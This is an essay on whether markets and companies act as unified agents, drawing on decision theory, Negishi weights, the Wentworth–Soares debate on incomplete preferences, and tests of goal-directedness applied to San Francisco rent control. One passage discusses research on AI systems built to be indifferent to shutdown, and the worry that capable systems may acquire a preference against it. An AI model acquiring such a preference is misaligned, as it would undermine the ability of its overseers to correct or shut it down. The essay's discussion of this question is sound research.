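Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for building the plant, and a majority votes against building it. List and Pettit discuss ways for a group to avoid such contradictions. For instance, the board could vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever follows from the results. It would then build the plant even though two of the three directors are against it. The decision follows from judgements the company has accepted, and nobody could predict it just by asking each director whether to build.

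Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out a puzzle in Pettit's account. People become a group agent when they undertake to reason collectively, but it's hard to see how a group can do this if it isn't already an agent. The founders may first act as individuals, each agreeing to follow a procedure. Traders in a market also agree to follow rules, but these rules cover property and payment and don't require them to reach a joint decision.

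The tin market meets at most the first condition. Its price arguably represents how scarce tin is. But the miner wants a high price and the can maker wants a low one, and no other state of the market ranks outcomes for both of them. Each acts on the price for his own reasons. Traders remove some contradictions between prices because they can profit from doing so, but the 3Com and Palm share prices stayed inconsistent for weeks when profiting was difficult. Even if prices were consistent, we couldn't infer from that what the market was trying to achieve.

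An organisation inside a market can be an agent even if the market isn't. For several decades, producing and consuming countries tried to keep the price of tin within a range through the International Tin Council. Its manager watched the market, bought tin when the price was low and sold when it was high, until the council ran out of money in 1985. The council plausibly met all three conditions, but the miners and can makers who traded at the resulting prices did not share its target.

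Some writers go further and say that a company's goals can differ from those of everyone in it. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as nonhuman, autonomous entities that pursue their missions without caring about people. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", argues that corporations acquire values of their own. In its example, Joe works for Apple and wants to make money for Joe. If Apple simply took on his goal, it would try to make money for Joe, but instead it tries to make money for Apple.

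One commenter replied that making money for Apple is an indirect way of making money for its shareholders, so the goal belongs to people. Another wrote that a company would want cheese if the people who built it had wanted cheese. Both replies explain where the company's goal came from, but the company can still have that goal, just as a person can have a goal his parents taught him.

A more serious objection is that companies are divided internally. *The UFAI among us* mentions that some people see executive pay in the United States as evidence that managers have diverted companies to their own ends. Less senior staff can do this too. If a company pays its sales staff for each machine sold, they may offer discounts so large that every sale loses money. The staff are then pursuing their bonuses, and if nobody corrects this, it is misleading to explain the sales by saying that the company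 wants profit.

But people also have conflicting desires, and someone who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake still has goals. A company looks like an agent pursuing profit if it has a working procedure for settling such conflicts, for example if the board notices the losses and changes the bonus scheme. Without one, it looks more like a collection of people pursuing their own ends. States vary in the same way. A government may subsidise tobacco farmers while paying for a campaign against smoking, but a cabinet can notice the contradiction and drop one of the policies.

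## Whether one utility function can describe a market

A market has no central authority to resolve its contradictions, but traders remove many of them for profit. Suppose a dealer will pay a small fee each time to swap silver for gold, gold for copper, and copper for silver. Other traders will repeat these swaps with him until his money runs out. A system is inexploitable if nobody can take it through a series of trades that leaves it with less and gives it nothing in return. Busy financial markets come close to this standard.

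The coherence theorems of decision theory imply, roughly, that a system that can't be exploited behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, so its choices fit a single ranking. This led John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, to ask what utility function the world's financial markets have, as he and Lorell recall in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). His first answer, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), was that in general they don't have one.

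Wentworth pointed out that the theorems rule out circular preferences but not missing ones. In his example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston if he came from Washington, but Boston to New York if he came from Philadelphia. Nobody can exploit this to drain his money, but no single ranking of cities fits his choices. His preferences are path-dependent, meaning they depend on where he came from. In a market, the distribution of wealth plays the same role as the traveller's last stop. It affects what the market will do next, and an observer who sees only prices or total quantities may miss it.

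### Two markets with the same goods

Imagine a market with 90 peppers, 90 mushrooms and two traders. Alice always spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and one third on mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. If Alice has a share *a* of the total wealth, the fraction of all wealth that the two of them spend on peppers is

(2/3)a + (1/3)(1 − a) = (1 + a)/3.

They spend the remaining (2 − a)/3 on mushrooms. There are equal numbers of peppers and mushrooms, so a mushroom costs (2 − a) ÷ (1 + a) peppers.

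| | Alice has 80% of the wealth | Alice has 20% of the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a mushroom | 2/3 of a pepper | 1.5 peppers |
| Alice's goods | 80 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 30 peppers, 10 mushrooms |
| Bob's goods | 10 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 80 mushrooms |

Now an outsider offers one pepper in exchange for one mushroom. In the first market, a mushroom is worth two thirds of a pepper, so Alice and Bob would both accept. In the second, it is worth one and a half peppers, so they would both refuse. Yet the two markets contain the same people with the same tastes and the same total quantities of goods. A utility function that depends only on those totals can't rank 91 peppers and 89 mushrooms both above and below 90 of each.

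The weather could determine which market the outsider meets. Suppose Alice farms a hillside that does well in wet years and Bob farms a valley that does well in dry ones. Their combined harvest is always 90 of each vegetable, but Alice has 80 percent of the wealth after a wet summer and 20 percent after a dry one.

Neither market can be exploited through trade alone. Traders accept only offers that leave them at least as well off as before. In both markets, the goods are already divided so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. If the group ended up with fewer peppers and fewer mushrooms, at least one trader would therefore be worse off.

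The protection doesn't cover changes in wealth that come from outside the trading. An outsider could trade one pepper for 1.4 mushrooms in a wet year, then one mushroom for 1.4 peppers in a dry year. He would end up 0.4 peppers and 0.4 mushrooms ahead, although everyone who traded with him was satisfied at the time. His gain comes from Alice and Bob, which matters when we ask whether they could do better by making agreements in advance.

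### What each market maximises

By the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if people always want more of something, nobody can influence prices, and everything people care about has a price.

When Alice is rich, all the goods together are worth 90 + 90 × 2/3 = 150 peppers, of which she has 120 and Bob has 30. If another division made Alice better off and Bob no worse off, her new goods would have to cost more than 120 peppers, because otherwise she would have bought them already, and his would have to cost at least 30. The two bundles would then cost more than 150 peppers in total, so there wouldn't be enough goods to provide both.

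The theorem applies equally to both columns of the table and gives no reason to prefer either. Arrow and Debreu (1954) also note the converse, that a competitive equilibrium can bring about any Pareto-optimal allocation. The same market could therefore produce a huge range of outcomes, depending on how wealth is distributed. The theorem does not hold when its conditions are not met, for example when a dye works pollutes a laundry's water without paying for the damage.

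Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved something closer to what Wentworth was looking for. A competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities, and each person's weight is the inverse of the extra utility she would get from a little more income. In the pepper example, suitable utilities are

Alice: (2/3) log(peppers) + (1/3) log(mushrooms)

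Bob: (1/3) log(peppers) + (2/3) log(mushrooms).

With logarithmic utilities, someone with twice as much wealth gets half as much from an extra dollar. Each trader's weight is therefore simply a share of total wealth, and the market maximises

a × (Alice's utility) + (1 − a) × (Bob's utility).

When a is 0.8, Alice's peppers have a weight of 0.8 × 2/3 in the sum and Bob's have a weight of 0.2 × 1/3, a ratio of eight to one. The sum is highest when they divide the peppers in that ratio, 80 to 10, as the market does. When a is 0.2, the ratio is one to two, which gives Alice 30 peppers and Bob 60. The same method gives the division of the mushrooms.

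We can also write each market's ranking in terms of the total number of peppers, P, and the total number of mushrooms, M. The first market acts like a single person who maximises 0.6 log P + 0.4 log M, and the second acts like one who maximises 0.4 log P + 0.6 log M. Each ranking is consistent, but moving wealth from Alice to Bob switches the market from one ranking to the other.

Negishi used the weights to prove that an equilibrium exists. His method starts with any weights and finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum. It then compares the cost of each person's goods with her wealth, and raises the weight of anyone with money left over. If Alice and Bob had equal weights in the first market, Alice would get 60 peppers and 30 mushrooms, and the two goods would have the same price, which we can set to 1. The 80 peppers and 60 mushrooms she owns would then be worth 140, but her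 new goods would cost only 90, so her weight has to rise. The distribution of wealth determines the weights, so we have to know who owns what before we can know what the market maximises.

The case for a single function is strongest when people's budgets are fixed in advance. Economists call this a Fisher market. *Matching Markets* (2021) gives the result that, if each buyer's utility is proportional to the amount of each good, the equilibrium maximises the geometric average of buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. This is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of their utilities. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (2021) treats a broader class of buyers, including Alice and Bob, whose utility doubles when the amounts of all their goods double. If budgets never changed, we could reasonably say that such a market had one utility function.

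This weighted sum of utilities favours the rich, even though it sounds like a measure of welfare. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) describes Negishi's weights as "one dollar one vote". It contrasts them with "one person one vote" weights, based on a suggestion by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who wanted the smallest improvement a person can notice to count equally for everyone. In the first pepper market, Alice's utility counts four times as much as Bob's only because she has four times as much wealth.

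### When one consumer can stand in for many

One consumer can reproduce a group's demand under every distribution of income only if moving a dollar from one person to another never changes what the group buys. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, explain the condition for this, which William Gorman found in 1953. For each good, everyone's Engel curve, which shows how much a person buys at each level of income, must be a straight line with the same slope. People may buy different amounts at the same income, but they must all spend an extra dollar in the same way.

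Alice and Bob fail this test. She spends 67 cents of an extra dollar on peppers and he spends 33, so moving a dollar from him to her raises spending on peppers by about 33 cents. Real people differ at least as much. A family that struggles to buy food would probably spend more of an extra $100 on groceries than a millionaire.

When Gorman's condition holds, a market has a representative agent, an imagined single chooser whose preferences would reproduce the behaviour of the whole market. When the condition fails, a market can still have one for a particular distribution of wealth. Each of the two pepper markets has one as long as Alice's share stays fixed. Kirman (1992) mentions this exception in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* The exception requires people to keep buying goods in the same proportions as they get richer, and relative incomes not to change with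 prices. He adds that few economists would find these assumptions plausible.

In most markets, prices change relative incomes because people own different things. When the price of peppers rises, pepper farmers become richer and spend the extra income according to their own tastes. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu found that total demand can therefore respond to prices in almost any way.

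Their results concern excess demand, the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. For ordinary consumers, three properties carry over from individuals to the group. Total excess demand changes without sudden jumps as prices change. Its total value is zero, because people can spend only what their possessions are worth. And it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price has no effect. Any pattern with these three properties could be produced by some population of ordinary consumers, at least for prices that aren't too close to zero.

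A group can therefore break a rule that each of its members obeys. Suppose Alice and Bob shop abroad with $180 between them, and peppers and mushrooms cost $1 each. If Alice has 80 percent of the money, they buy 108 peppers and 72 mushrooms. If she has 20 percent, they buy 72 peppers and 108 mushrooms. They could have afforded either basket both times, so the group has chosen each over the other. No consistent individual with strict preferences would do this. In the theorems, the prices themselves move wealth between Alice and Bob.

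The same results allow a market to have several equilibria, including unstable ones that prices move away from after a small disturbance. In such a market, even the traders' tastes and possessions don't determine where prices end up.

But the theorems show only that ordinary consumers could produce markets this erratic, not that real markets are. They are also consistent with the first welfare theorem, since a market can have several equilibria that are each Pareto-optimal.

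The strange cases can occur even when people are very similar. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that any pattern with the three properties is still possible when everybody has identical tastes and almost the same income.

Kirman describes work by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which differences between people make total demand more regular, provided incomes or tastes are spread widely enough. In Grandmont's example, people don't even have to maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets, much like the random traders in Gode and Sunder's auctions. If tastes were spread out as far as Grandmont's method allows, the group would behave exactly like one consumer. Kirman objects that this consumer doesn't represent the people in the group in any meaningful way.

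Jackson and Yariv also prove that when people consume their own goods, a representative can belong to the same family of utility functions as the people she represents only if utility is linear, meaning that the hundredth pepper adds as much utility as the first. If everyone has logarithmic utility, for example, their representative cannot have logarithmic utility too.

This is consistent with the pepper example, where 0.6 log P + 0.4 log M describes a group with logarithmic utilities. Jackson and Yariv require the representative's utility to match the group's for every possible division of the goods, including bad ones. If Alice took all the peppers, Bob's utility would fall without limit, but a function of the totals wouldn't change. The pepper market's function works only because the market always divides the goods in a particular way. It can be used to predict how the market responds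 to an outside offer, but not to measure how well a given division serves Alice and Bob.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

To study unemployment or taxes, economists often modelled millions of consumers as one, giving the whole economy a single set of preferences. Kirman thought this was unjustified even if every consumer is a perfect maximiser, because "there is simply no direct relation between individual and collective behavior."

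He also pointed out that a policy may change the representative. Suppose a government taxes Alice, who has 80 percent of the wealth, and gives the money to Bob until they have equal shares. The original representative, who maximises 0.6 log P + 0.4 log M, would be paying the tax to herself, so an economist who relied on her would predict no change in prices. But the price of a mushroom would rise from two thirds of a pepper to one pepper.

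Kirman also objects that even a representative who always makes the same choices as the group may prefer the first of two situations when every member prefers the second. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984, with two consumers who had fixed shares of total income. This can't happen in the pepper example, because if Alice and Bob are both better off, any weighted sum of their utilities is higher too. But Jerison's example shows that a function can predict a market's purchases perfectly without being a guide to what anyone in the market wants, and in such a case it would be very misleading to call the function's maximum the market's goal.

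If a model with one consumer doesn't fit the data, economists can't tell whether they were wrong about how people behave or wrong to treat them as one person. Kirman's example is total consumption in the United States, which changed more smoothly than a standard theory of saving predicted for a single individual. In Richard Clarida's model, everyone follows that theory but people differ in age, and total consumption is smooth.

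An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of different workers who couldn't fully insure themselves or freely choose their hours, then looked for a single household whose preferences would explain the resulting totals. Those preferences had to be strange, either unstable or without the usual diminishing gains from having more. Economists often find the same when they fit a single household to American data. A sufficiently odd function might still fit, but one that has to change from year to year doesn't do much to answer Wentworth's question.

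### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, disputed Wentworth's argument in 2023 because he thought it described outcomes too coarsely. Alice gaining a pepper and Bob gaining a pepper are different outcomes, and it isn't irrational for a market to value them differently. If we keep track of who has what, the distribution of wealth is no longer a hidden variable.

That removes the apparent contradiction in the pepper example, because the two markets start from different outcomes. But it leaves a gap in the ranking. Trade never moves the market between the allocation in which Alice is rich and the one in which Bob is, because one of them would refuse. Wentworth compared this to a committee in which every member has a veto. He had argued that any consistent set of preferences with gaps, over a finite number of options, is equivalent to such a committee, with each member having their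 own utility function.

Soares replied that capable traders wouldn't leave such gaps alone if they could gain by closing them. Imagine a market that receives two offers:

- Alice gives up one pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms.
- Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms.

Alice vetoes one offer and Bob vetoes the other, so the market refuses both. If it accepted both, Bob would be no better or worse off and Alice would gain two peppers. She could then give one to Bob, and each of them would have one more pepper than before.

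An ordinary market would do better than this even without Soares's advice. If a mushroom is worth two thirds of a pepper, Bob can pay Alice 1.75 mushrooms for the pepper she gives up, and they both gain from the first offer alone. The veto is a problem only if the traders can't compensate each other, or if doing so costs too much.

Soares had an answer for that case too. Suppose Alice and Bob can't pay each other at all, and they know they will soon receive one of two offers, with equal chances. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they keep their vetoes, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer arrives, each of them gains on average

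0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499,999.50 dollars.

The two farmers could make a similar agreement about the weather. Suppose they both think wet and dry summers are equally likely. Without an agreement, Alice gets either 80 peppers and 60 mushrooms or 30 peppers and 10 mushrooms, depending on the summer. If they agree to share the wealth equally every year, she always gets 60 peppers and 30 mushrooms. Because her utility is logarithmic, she would give up as much as 18 percent of this guaranteed amount to avoid the gamble, and so would Bob.

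Once the farmers sign the agreement, a mushroom trades for exactly one pepper in both wet and dry years, so the outsider can no longer profit by trading with them in both. Each farmer signs for selfish reasons, but the agreement gives the group a single, stable utility function. The group acts like one person who maximises 0.5 log P + 0.5 log M.

Soares was describing what sufficiently capable participants would do. He accepted that many existing systems are better at avoiding exploitation than at taking sure gains.

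### The pizza contract

Wentworth came to agree with Soares that his own original argument was wrong, because it allowed for trade in goods but not for contracts. He and David Lorell then wrote the reply, *Why Not Subagents?*, which has an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

In their example, John and David share a pizza and are sometimes offered a swap for another. They accept only if both prefer the new one. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John ranks anchovy below both pepperoni and mushroom, while David ranks it above them. So they never swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David does.

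No utility function fits this behaviour if we treat a missing preference as a tie. Anchovy would have to tie with both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would have equal utility. But both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences "strongly incomplete".

The two men can improve their prospects with a contract. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If both promises always applied, the pair might get anchovy too rarely for David's liking. So when they sign, they randomly decide whether a promise takes effect, using odds that keep anchovy as likely as before.

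Suppose John and David start with a cheese pizza and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. The odds then work out if John's promise always applies and David's applies with probability two thirds.

| Final pizza | John's utility | David's utility | Chance without contract | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4 in 64 | 1 in 64 |
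| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14 in 64 | 17 in 64 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9 in 64 | 9 in 64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 in 64 | 37 in 64 |

The contract only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both men prefer. Each man's average utility rises from 3.23 to 3.28. The pair behave like a single maximiser whether or not David's promise takes effect. If it does, they rank the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If it doesn't, they rank pepperoni and anchovy equally, and the rest of the order stays the same.

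Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works in general. Whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, a suitable contract can shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so the members have a reason to keep contracting until their preferences are no longer strongly incomplete. They ask economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent why they aren't rich, since anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge a share of the gains.

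They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several of its weaknesses. For example, John and David ignore future swaps when they decide whether to accept an offer, but consider them when they sign the contract. If they always considered future swaps, they might accept a mushroom pizza in order to trade it for a vegetarian's spare sausage pizza. The value of each pizza would then change with time and new information, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

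### What could stop traders from contracting

The pizza contract creates a gain that John and David have to divide. If David's promise applies with any probability between 5/12 and 1, both of them do better than without a contract, but John wants the highest probability possible and David the lowest. David may exaggerate how much he likes anchovy, or either man may refuse a reasonable offer in the hope of a better one. Soares thought that capable traders would settle such conflicts by agreeing on what is fair, but traders who both want a fair deal can still disagree about which deal is fair.

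Contracts cost more to negotiate in larger groups. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 traders, and many useful contracts would involve more than two of them. If a contract is worth $3 to each person but costs each of them $50 to negotiate, they are right not to sign it. The missing contract is then not free money, which may be why economists don't get rich by arranging such contracts. Banks and insurers do earn money by arranging contracts that spread risk, so the argument is partly right, but those contracts cover only some of the risks people face.

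A contract must also hold when somebody regrets it. If John already has a mushroom pizza when the anchovy offer arrives, he loses by keeping his promise. Alice may weed her hillside less carefully once Bob is entitled to half of whatever she grows. Courts and inspections reduce these problems but cost money. Some of the people whose wealth will matter in fifty years haven't been born, so nobody can sign a contract with them today.

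Differences in belief raise another difficulty, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Suppose Alice puts the chance of a wet summer at 80 percent and Bob puts it at only 20 percent. Each expects to be the rich one, so neither wants to give up much in the good year to be safe in the bad one. With their logarithmic utilities and these exact beliefs, no insurance contract would be acceptable to both. Alice's share of the wealth keeps moving between 80 and 20 percent, and the group keeps accepting a pepper in exchange for a mushroom in wet years and refusing the trade in dry ones.

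Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people with different beliefs could make bets instead. Here the farmers' unequal harvests already have the same effect as a bet, so betting would gain them nothing. We can still describe the group as maximising a single utility function, but only if the group's taste for mushrooms depends on the weather, although neither Alice's nor Bob's does. Such a function meets the technical definition, but it obscures the disagreement that explains the group's behaviour.

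All these examples also assume that people know what they want before they sign. If Buchanan was right that preferences form during trade, nobody could write a complete contract in advance.

### Whether a rational system needs a complete ranking

AI researchers have a practical reason to care about the dispute over missing preferences. Elliott Thornley has proposed building AI systems that have no preference about when someone shuts them down, so that they have no reason to prevent it. If Wentworth and Lorell are right that capable systems tend to complete their preferences, such a system might acquire a preference about when it is shut down.

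A person with the same gaps in his preferences as John and David together could swap pepperoni for anchovy, which he considers neither better nor worse, and then swap anchovy for mushroom on the same grounds. He would end up with mushroom, which he likes less than pepperoni. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that a system can keep such gaps without ever choosing something needlessly bad.

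Petersen's solution is a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. A person following it compares whole plans instead of single swaps, and rejects any plan if he would strictly prefer the result of another that was available. After giving up pepperoni, he keeps the anchovy. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty. He wouldn't need the pizza contract either, because he would see that the plan in the last column of the table is better than the one beside it, and adopt it.

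Wentworth replied in the comments that this only moves the problem to the start, because once the person has picked a plan, he behaves as if he had complete preferences that fit it. Petersen answered that picking an option doesn't show that you prefer it. His example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might have gone to the water instead, and it might do so next time. Petersen also finds that when systems discover new options along the way, the gaps in their preferences can shrink in some cases, but only up to a limit.

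As Wentworth suggests, a system can be treated as a maximiser if the aim is only to predict what it will do after it has chosen a plan. But Wentworth and Lorell made the stronger claim that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", and Petersen gives good reason to doubt it. Several plans may be equally free of waste, and a system can avoid waste without ranking them.

Petersen's result is hard to apply to markets because, as he points out, it concerns a single agent. His rule requires someone to look at all the plans open to the group and choose one. A market has nobody to do this, so Alice and Bob can act on a common plan only if they negotiate it, which involves costs and disagreements.

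If they succeed, the plan will still reflect their wealth when they agreed to it. Alice and Bob agreed on equal shares because their farms were equally valuable on average. If Alice had also owned half the valley, she would have negotiated a larger share, and the group would have maximised a different utility function even though their tastes and harvests were the same.

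## What tests of goal-directedness say about a market

A market can appear goal-directed when a government interferes with it, even if no single utility function describes it. Suppose a city buys 700 loaves of bread a day at $3 each, and the government caps the price at $2. Bakers then bake only 600 loaves, but demand would fall to 600 only at a price of $4. So people queue until the wait deters the last buyer as much as an extra $2 would. For that buyer, the $2 price and the wait together are equivalent to a price of $4, which is $1 more than before the cap.

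Bakers may also use cheaper flour, or keep some loaves under the counter for customers who pay extra. If the government bans the trade altogether, smugglers take it over. If the currency collapses, people pay in foreign money or goods.

Several features of markets suggest an agent. Markets last a long time and adapt to changes around them. Earlier events affect later ones through stocks, contracts and expectations that no single trader controls. Markets respond differently to different interventions and often recover from disruption. An observer can check all of this without knowing what anyone is thinking.

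But a river has the same features. It lasts for centuries and finds a new course when a landslide blocks the old one. Past floods carved the bed it follows today. It forms a lake behind a dam, slows where its channel is widened, and returns after a drought. We need stricter tests, and a well-measured case to try them on, to decide whether a market is more like a river or a mouse looking for food.

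### Rent control in San Francisco

In 1979, San Francisco limited rent increases in existing buildings. The law exempted new buildings, as well as owner-occupied buildings with up to four flats, because legislators saw their landlords as less driven by profit. Voters narrowly removed the exemption for small buildings in November 1994, but only for those built by 1979. The limit now applied to a four-flat house from 1979 but not to a similar one from 1980.

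Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2018), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They combined people's address histories with property records and compared small buildings built in 1900–1979 with ones built in 1980–1990 in the same zip codes.

Tenants with rent control stayed longer. In 2000–2004, about 18 percent of the tenants without it still lived at their 1993 address, and rent control raised that share by 3.5 percentage points. Many of the tenants who stayed would otherwise have left San Francisco.

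Landlords had the opposite incentive. They could charge a new tenant the market rent, or escape the limits completely by selling flats to people who would live there or by putting up a new building. The number of renters in the newly controlled buildings eventually fell by about 15 percent compared with the other group, and the number in flats still under rent control fell by about 25 percent.

The response also varied between neighbourhoods.

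| Effect of rent control | Areas where house prices rose faster | Areas where house prices rose more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Renters living in the buildings | Down 21% | Down 11% |
| Owners living in the buildings | Up 12% | Up 6% |
| Conversion to individually owned flats | Up 10% | Up 5.8% |
| Demolition and rebuilding | Up 3.2% | Up 9.3% |

Landlords removed more rental housing where they could gain more from it. Diamond and colleagues suggest that landlords rebuilt less in expensive areas because planning rules make new construction very hard there. If so, owners who couldn't easily rebuild removed their rentals in another way, and this kind of behaviour makes a market look goal-directed.

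Comparing old and new buildings can't show how rent control affected rents across the city, since a general rise would affect both groups. Diamond and colleagues estimate that the loss of rental housing raised citywide rents by 5.1 percent, but this figure depends on further assumptions about how supply affects rents.

### Whether the market or the landlords responded

A landlord's own finances are enough to explain why she converts a flat and sells it. Suppose a flat would earn $18,000 a year after costs at the market rent but only $12,000 under rent control, and investors want a return of 5 percent. The flat is then worth $18,000 ÷ 0.05 = $360,000 without rent control and $240,000 with it. If converting the flat costs $60,000 and it then sells for $400,000, she gets $340,000. She should therefore convert it if it is under rent control and keep renting it out if it isn't. She can decide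 this without knowing what other landlords are doing or having a view about housing in San Francisco.

The rise in rents across the city is different, because no landlord decided on it and no single conversion could have caused it. It is an effect of the market as a whole but, as with the polluted lake, that doesn't make it a goal.

The landlords' separate choices don't rule out the market having a goal either, since a mouse can have goals even if its nerve cells don't. Researchers have proposed several tests that apply to a whole system, whatever its parts are like.

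### Whether beliefs and desires help to predict a market

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting what it will do. Dennett called this way of looking at a system the intentional stance.

Suppose San Francisco's housing market wants each home to go to whoever will pay most for it. This correctly predicts that richer people would move into the converted buildings. Diamond and colleagues estimate that the new residents' incomes were at least 18 percent higher than those of people in comparable buildings, judging by the neighbourhoods they came from. But it is wrong about the tenants who stayed because of rent control, often in flats that somebody else would have paid more for. It also doesn't explain why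 a building from 1979 was more likely to change hands than a similar one from 1980.

We make better predictions by ascribing goals to the participants than to the market. Landlords want money, tenants want to keep a cheap flat, and both know the law. From this we can predict which buildings landlords will convert, where they will convert most, and which tenants will stay. Ascribing a goal to the market as well doesn't improve these predictions.

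People are different because we have no better way to predict what they do than from their beliefs and desires. If a woman wants to be in another city by noon, we can predict that she will catch a morning train, but nobody could predict this from the state of her nerve cells. Whether there is a better way depends partly on what the observer knows. A scientist who could follow every nerve cell might not need to mention the woman's desires, and an investor who knows nothing about the other traders may find it useful to say that "the market expects" an interest rate cut. However, this ascribes only a belief to the market. To use the intentional stance fully, the investor would also have to say what the market wants, and it is hard to see what that would add.

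The intentional stance adds little for a thermostat either. We predict the same behaviour whether we say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees or that it turns the heating on below 20 degrees.

### Whether a market returns to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) proposes a test that doesn't mention beliefs or desires. An "optimizing system" tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction. One of his examples is a group of builders in a sealed chamber with materials, food and a plan for a house. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day and still finish the house, only later. By contrast, moving one ball on a billiard table during a shot can completely change where the others end up.

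A housing market, like the builders, can return to a similar outcome after a disturbance. Suppose a fire destroys a tenth of a city's flats, but incomes, laws and building costs stay the same. Rents rise, building becomes more profitable, and the number of flats gradually returns to roughly its old level. The market recovers only from states within a limited basin. If the fire also destroyed the land records and nobody knew who owned what, rebuilding might never start. Not all markets recover this way, since some could have several equilibria or an unstable one.

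Rent control is harder to interpret because the result depends on how we describe the market's target. The market failed the test if the target was the way people lived in 1994, because it kept moving away from that state. It passed if the target was any state in which no owner could gain by changing the use of her building, because conversions moved it in that direction. But the second target is so broad that it fits both a city full of rented flats and a city with none. Almost any system would pass if we described its target as whatever state it settles into under the circumstances. A metal bar that is hot at one end would pass, because its temperature evens out from a huge range of starting states, though nobody thinks the bar has a goal.

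Flint also considers whether we can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part it changes. This is easy for a robot moving a vase. The robot can cope if somebody moves the vase, but slight damage to the robot may stop it completely. A tree can't be divided this way, since it makes no sense to ask which part of it makes the rest grow. Markets are more like trees. If a quarter of the landlords retired, others would buy their buildings and make similar decisions.

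Even if a market clearly passed Flint's test for an optimizing system, that wouldn't settle whether it is goal-directed. Flint counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system, and a tree as an optimizing system that is not a goal-directed agent. A barrier would stop the ball, but adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can find another route, such as lifting the ball over the barrier.

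### Whether a market would adapt if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agents on this ability to find another route. It defines them as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock of the right size can block a pipe very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

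Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is a 90 percent chance that cheese is on the right and a 10 percent chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses only 75 percent of the time, and slips to the other side otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent.

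If it chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 30 percent. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, choosing left gives a 70 percent chance. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to left was moving for the sake of the cheese, whereas one that turns right out of habit will not switch.

Kenton and colleagues add a check to rule out coincidences. The experimenters make the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by moving the mouse to a random square whatever it does. If the mouse was choosing in order to get the cheese, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. If it still does, something else must be causing the response.

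San Francisco's landlords do well on this test. Converting a flat built in 1979 frees it from rent control, but a flat built in 1980 is not under rent control to begin with. The same action therefore had different consequences in two similar groups of buildings, and landlords chose it more often where it helped them.

To test the market itself, we have to decide what its action is and what the action might be for. The most natural suggestion is that the market raises rents to get more homes built. Suppose the city bans all construction, so higher rents can't produce more homes. A system that raised rents to get homes built would stop or try something else. But the market, like the miswired thermostat, would carry on. Rents would still rise after a fire, and would probably stay high for longer because nobody could replace the lost flats.

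Rents would also keep rising in a shortage if the increases did nothing to ration the existing flats, which is another purpose we could suggest for them. If the government paid every tenant's rent in full, higher rents would no longer put anybody off, and landlords would raise them even more. In both cases, rents keep responding to a shortage after we remove the response's supposed purpose, because landlords charge more to earn more.

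This verdict depends on describing the market in enough detail to show individual landlords. Suppose we record only the type of housing a district provides and its landlords' total profit. If a new law makes condos more profitable than rented flats, the district switches to condos, so it looks like a single agent pursuing profit.

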